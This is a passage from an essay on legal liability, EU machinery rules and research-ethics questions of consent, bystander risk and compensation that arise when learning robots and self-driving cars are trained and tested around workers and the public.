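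An injured person would find it difficult to prove a defect in a policy that lasted ten minutes, but the European Union's directive helps. Anyone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to disprove either presumption. Developers therefore have a good reason to keep a copy of every version of the policy, including those that ran for only a few boxes.

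A company can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defense looks weak for a robot without fixed limits on its speed and force, even if the developer argues that nobody could have predicted what the forty-first version would do, because everyone in the field knows that a policy can behave unpredictably during training. Member states can remove the defense for certain kinds of product.

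The directive differs most clearly from the Florida result when a third party is partly at fault. The manufacturer of a defective product still has to pay the injured person in full, and can then try to recover some of the money from others. If a court applying that rule had found the car defective and valued the losses at the same amount, Tesla would have owed the victims all $129 million, not 33% of it. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone they are responsible for, can reduce the payment. No contract can exclude this liability to the injured person, so a notice at the factory door wouldn't protect the manufacturer.

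The directive still leaves gaps. A company isn't liable as a manufacturer if it has neither sold the product nor put it into service, and putting it into service means using it for the first time in a commercial activity. A pilot on a working production line probably counts, but a university's experiment may not. Claims also normally expire ten years after the product first went on the market or into service. A substantial modification restarts that period, but planned training doesn't. A robot that has been learning in service for eleven years could therefore injure someone while running a policy it learned that morning, and the victim might have no claim under the directive based on the robot itself.

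### European rules before anyone gets hurt

The Machinery Regulation covers the design of machines before sale and applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess, including safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behavior.

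Under this requirement, a person detector that keeps learning and stops the robot would need an outside assessment, but the packing policy wouldn't need one merely because it learns, as long as a separate system keeps people safe. The regulation still requires a self-changing machine's control system to keep the machine within its defined task and space. This resembles the engineering method of putting fixed limits around a policy that can change freely.

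Some of the European Union's other design requirements are hard to reconcile with training by human feedback. Machines should rarely need an operator to intervene, and any intervention must be easy and safe, but the operator teaches the packing robot by taking over from it. Where protective devices guard against moving parts, those parts must not be able to start while the operator can reach them, which would rule out many quick ways of resetting a scene. The regulation doesn't cover machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, or most motor vehicles, so it doesn't protect some of the people closest to early training.

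*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) criticized the overlap between the EU's machinery rules and its AI Act as confusing. The EU has since removed much of that overlap through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which appeared on 24 July 2026. In future, only the Machinery Regulation will set requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that works on safety standards. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French organization for workplace risks, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

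But the new AI requirements for machinery don't exist yet. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them, according to *EU AI Act Update* on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The Machinery Regulation could therefore apply for more than 18 months without them. Perlo and colleagues also argue that existing rules for robots are poorly suited to continuous learning. The Commission could address this by specifying which changes to a robot's policy require a new test.

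### Broken equipment and stopped lines

None of this helps an owner whose equipment breaks. The European Union's directive excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes and to the defective product itself, so a household could claim for a television that a robot knocked over, but not for the robot. American courts also generally leave purely commercial losses to the contract between the companies.

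Suppose the packing robot crushes its own $4,000 gripper, spoils $6,000 worth of goods and stops the line for six hours at $2,000 an hour. The owner loses $22,000. Commercial contracts commonly make the supplier responsible for direct damage but not for lost production, so the developer would pay $10,000 and the owner would bear the other $12,000. If the contract also limits the developer's liability to one month's fee of $5,000, the owner's share rises to $17,000.

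Training is more likely to cause frequent small losses than one large one, and the owner's insurance may cover almost none of them. A policy with a $10,000 deductible would pay nothing toward the remaining $5,000 of damage. Cover for lost production often starts only after a waiting period, and if that were 24 hours, the insurer would pay nothing for a six-hour stop.

A contract that treated training hours separately from production hours would change the developer's incentives. The developer could pay for stoppages during training, or reduce its fee in return for the data. If the customer leases the robot instead of buying it, the developer also has to replace the gripper, unless the lease makes the customer responsible. These arrangements are only between the companies. If the developer agrees to reimburse the customer for injury claims, the injured cleaner doesn't receive any more money,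 although the agreement can ensure that a solvent company can pay.

### Testing robots and testing medicines

Paying someone after an injury doesn't show that it was acceptable to expose them to the risk. Medical researchers normally need people's consent first. In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) argue for similar protections when companies test risky machines around people. They want developers to get informed consent, keep existing safeguards and report harm publicly, but don't call for randomized trials or heavy testing of every robot before release.

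The principle about existing safeguards comes from a rule that doctors can't normally withhold the best proven treatment to test a new one. Millar and Heppner regard Volvo's automatic braking as the equivalent of that treatment in the Tempe crash, and Uber switched it off, removing its protection from everyone on the road. The medical guidelines they cite allow a new treatment to replace the old one if evidence suggests it is at least as good. By analogy, Uber could have switched off Volvo's system after showing that its own protected pedestrians equally well. A packing-line developer could likewise remove a fence only after showing that the replacement was as safe. This is the most practical of the three principles because it protects people without needing their consent.

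Reports of harm could also determine when a test has to stop. Millar and Heppner suggest that an industry could agree on a threshold and halt a test that exceeds it. For a packing robot, near misses should count toward the threshold.

Consent is much harder. Millar and Heppner say developers should at least tell people that they are part of an experiment, explain its purpose and risks, and give them a real chance to opt out. They note that the usual software license agreements wouldn't be enough. A developer could do all this for a supervisor in an afternoon, but a pedestrian can avoid test cars only by staying off the street.

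Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, accept that developers can't ask every member of the public for consent. They point to emergency medicine research, where patients may be unconscious. US rules allow some of these studies without individual consent if an ethics board approves them and the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish the results. Goedicke and colleagues think approval by public authorities could play a similar role for test cars, if the authorities get enough data to make an informed decision. Arizona's oversight of Uber fell well short of that standard.

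Most fields outside medicine don't require informed consent, and companies experiment on people all the time, as jefftk points out in *Experiments and Consent* (2019), a blog post written after public criticism of Uber's tests. But most of those experiments can't physically injure anyone. In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) finds it hard to justify that the same test may need an ethics review if public money pays for it but not if a company does. Universities and companies that work together can also leave the risky part to whichever partner has fewer rules. A university laboratory that developed a packing policy could avoid its own ethics board by letting the company run the sessions with workers.

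### Are bystanders owed the same as research subjects?

Some philosophers think consent matters less for bystanders. Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, argues that researchers use their subjects as a means of getting results, so they normally need the subjects' consent before exposing them to substantial risk. Researchers may put bystanders at risk too, but they don't use them, so they need bystanders' consent less often.

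On the packing line, this distinction separates the supervisor, whose corrections train the policy, from a cleaner who walks past. It is less clear on a road, where a test car records how pedestrians move and the developer uses the recordings to improve the car's predictions. A pedestrian there may be partly a subject and partly a bystander. The distinction also gives a developer an odd incentive to delete footage of the cleaner, which could weaken the case for asking the cleaner's consent without making the arm any less dangerous.

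US research rules treat study participants and bystanders differently. According to the essay *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, the rules set no specific limit on risks to bystanders and don't require their consent. The essay cites Holly Fernandez Lynch's objection that this is hard to reconcile with the equal moral status of the two groups. One way to resolve the conflict would be to extend participants' protections to bystanders.

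Eyal, in *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics*, also wants to protect bystanders, but by counting the harm to them rather than requiring their consent. He argues that such harm matters even when it is only a side effect and nobody knows in advance who will suffer it. This seems the better starting point for machine safety, because a collision does the same damage whether or not the victim's data trained the policy. Consent still matters for supervisors, who can realistically give it. People walking past usually can't, which gives developers more reason to keep the risk to them very low.

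In *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, Berkey argues that while self-driving cars share roads with human drivers, carmakers should first reduce total harm and then spread the remaining risk as equally as possible, unless there is a strong moral reason not to. In one of his examples, a self-driving car meets a bus in its lane on a cliff road. If the car continues, there is a 90% chance that all 31 people on the bus will die. If it drives into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying and the bus will almost certainly be safe. A car programmed always to protect its occupant would continue, even though the expected number of deaths is about 28 if it continues and less than half a death if it hits the wall.

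Berkey is especially concerned that wealthier people will own self-driving cars at first, so cars that favor their occupants would move risk onto poorer drivers. He also thinks people who introduce a danger for their own benefit should probably bear more of it than pedestrians, who put nobody else at risk.

Berkey writes about how carmakers program cars, not how they test them, but his argument also applies to training. It would be wrong for a developer to reduce its own costs by moving risk onto the lowest-paid people on the floor. Keeping total harm low isn't enough to prevent this. Berkey notes that minimizing harm on the road tends to equalize people's risks because nobody knows in advance where they will be in a crash. He makes an exception for people who regularly take the same unusual route. The packing-line supervisor fits that exception because the same person stands beside the same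 arm every shift.

### Paid, invited or simply nearby

Of the people exposed, the supervisor has most plausibly agreed to the risk, because the job involves working near the robot and pays a wage. But wages compensate for danger only if the worker knows about it and can take another job. An agency worker who turns down a training shift may not get another. US safety rules protect people who refuse dangerous work only in narrow circumstances, such as when they reasonably fear death or serious injury and there is no time to call an inspector. A vague worry about a new version of the robot's control policy would rarely qualify. Whether a worker could switch to a different task without losing pay is a better test of consent than whether they accepted the job.

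The buyer of a household robot such as NEO can agree to its remote sessions but can't really agree for everyone else in the home. Passers-by have usually agreed to nothing. The parking attendant in Tempe was at work when she walked behind Starship's robot, but the university paid her to look after a garage, and taking that job didn't mean she had accepted a risk from Starship.

Surveys could show what people near test machines would accept, but they can't replace each person's consent. In 2017 the cycling group BikePGH surveyed pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing self-driving cars. Respondents who had encountered one expected greater safety benefits than those who hadn't. Familiarity may have reassured them, but people chose whether to answer, and those who liked the technology may also have been more likely to notice the cars. Respondents could also expect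 a benefit without agreeing to the test. Researchers would learn more by choosing people at random from the streets or workplaces where tests take place and asking whether they knew about the test, whether they could avoid it, and what would make it acceptable.

### The cost of being too careful

Delay can also kill people. Eyal argues that medical review boards don't have to answer for being too cautious, although patients may die while they wait for a treatment. Suppose self-driving cars would eventually save 1,000 lives a year. A safeguard that delayed all of that benefit by a week would lead to about 19 deaths, probably more than it could prevent in a small test fleet.

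The argument holds only if the safeguard delays the technology, and many safeguards don't. The main cost of putting a second person in each test car is wages, and if one company slows down, its competitors can continue. Accidents cause delays too, as the Tempe crash did for Uber. The benefit also has to be likely, and a company that hopes to sell the technology isn't a neutral judge of whether it is.

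The case for hurrying is weaker for a packing robot. A working robot might spare people back strain, so delay does some harm to health, but few people will die from packing boxes by hand in the meantime. In either case, the people who benefit later aren't necessarily those who take the risk now. A large future benefit may justify a test, but it also gives the developer a reason to pay generously for any injuries the test causes.

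### Making the beneficiary pay

A no-fault fund could compensate injured visitors and passers-by, much as workers' compensation covers employees. The European Union's directive lets member states use such schemes, preferably without taxpayer funding, when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. The United States' fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose, is a precedent.

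For robots, developers could pay into the fund for each hour of training. If one bystander suffered a $50,000 injury every 100,000 hours, the fund would need 50 cents an hour plus its running costs. A fleet of 96 robots working day and night would contribute about $420,000 a year, enough for eight such injuries. The injury rate and the cost are invented, and nobody could set a real charge accurately without better records of exposure. A flat charge would give careful developers no advantage, so the charge should depend on injuries and near misses. Companies might then hide near misses, so someone would have to check the robots' logs.

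Compulsory insurance keeps the ordinary liability rules but makes it more likely that there will be money to pay a claim. Its value depends on the required amount. Carey reports that Arizona requires operators of delivery robots to carry "up to $10,000" in liability insurance, though "up to" normally describes a maximum. If the requirement is that low, it wouldn't cover the average Ohio claim for a robot-related injury that left someone temporarily unable to work. Insurance also doesn't help someone who can't prove fault, so a no-fault fund would protect bystanders better.

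Companies could spread the benefits of a test by sharing its data instead of paying out money. Goedicke and colleagues argue that the public takes an immediate risk while companies get most of the immediate benefit, and that shared data would give the public some of its benefit sooner. They would require companies to publish details of how their test fleets operate, with more about crashes, near-crashes and cases in which the automation disengaged. If one company's car can't recognize a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, other companies could then check their own cars for the same fault instead of discovering it on the road.

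Sharing sensor records is a good way to prevent repeated accidents but a poor way to compensate anyone. Access to Starship's records would not pay for the parking attendant's treatment. The recordings can also expose the people in them, so a trusted organization would have to control access, as Goedicke and colleagues propose. They describe sharing as an imperfect substitute for consent. That description seems generous unless the community can use the data to stop or change a test.

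Workers have a better chance of influencing a test because they can take part in the risk assessment. EU employers already have to consult workers or their representatives on health and safety. For the packing line, the consultation should include the cleaner and the agency staff, who know which shortcuts people take and when the floor is crowded. Consulting them is inexpensive, but it will achieve little if the developer can replace the policy the next day without telling anyone. The workers would need notice of updates, access to the near-miss record and the power to halt training without losing pay.
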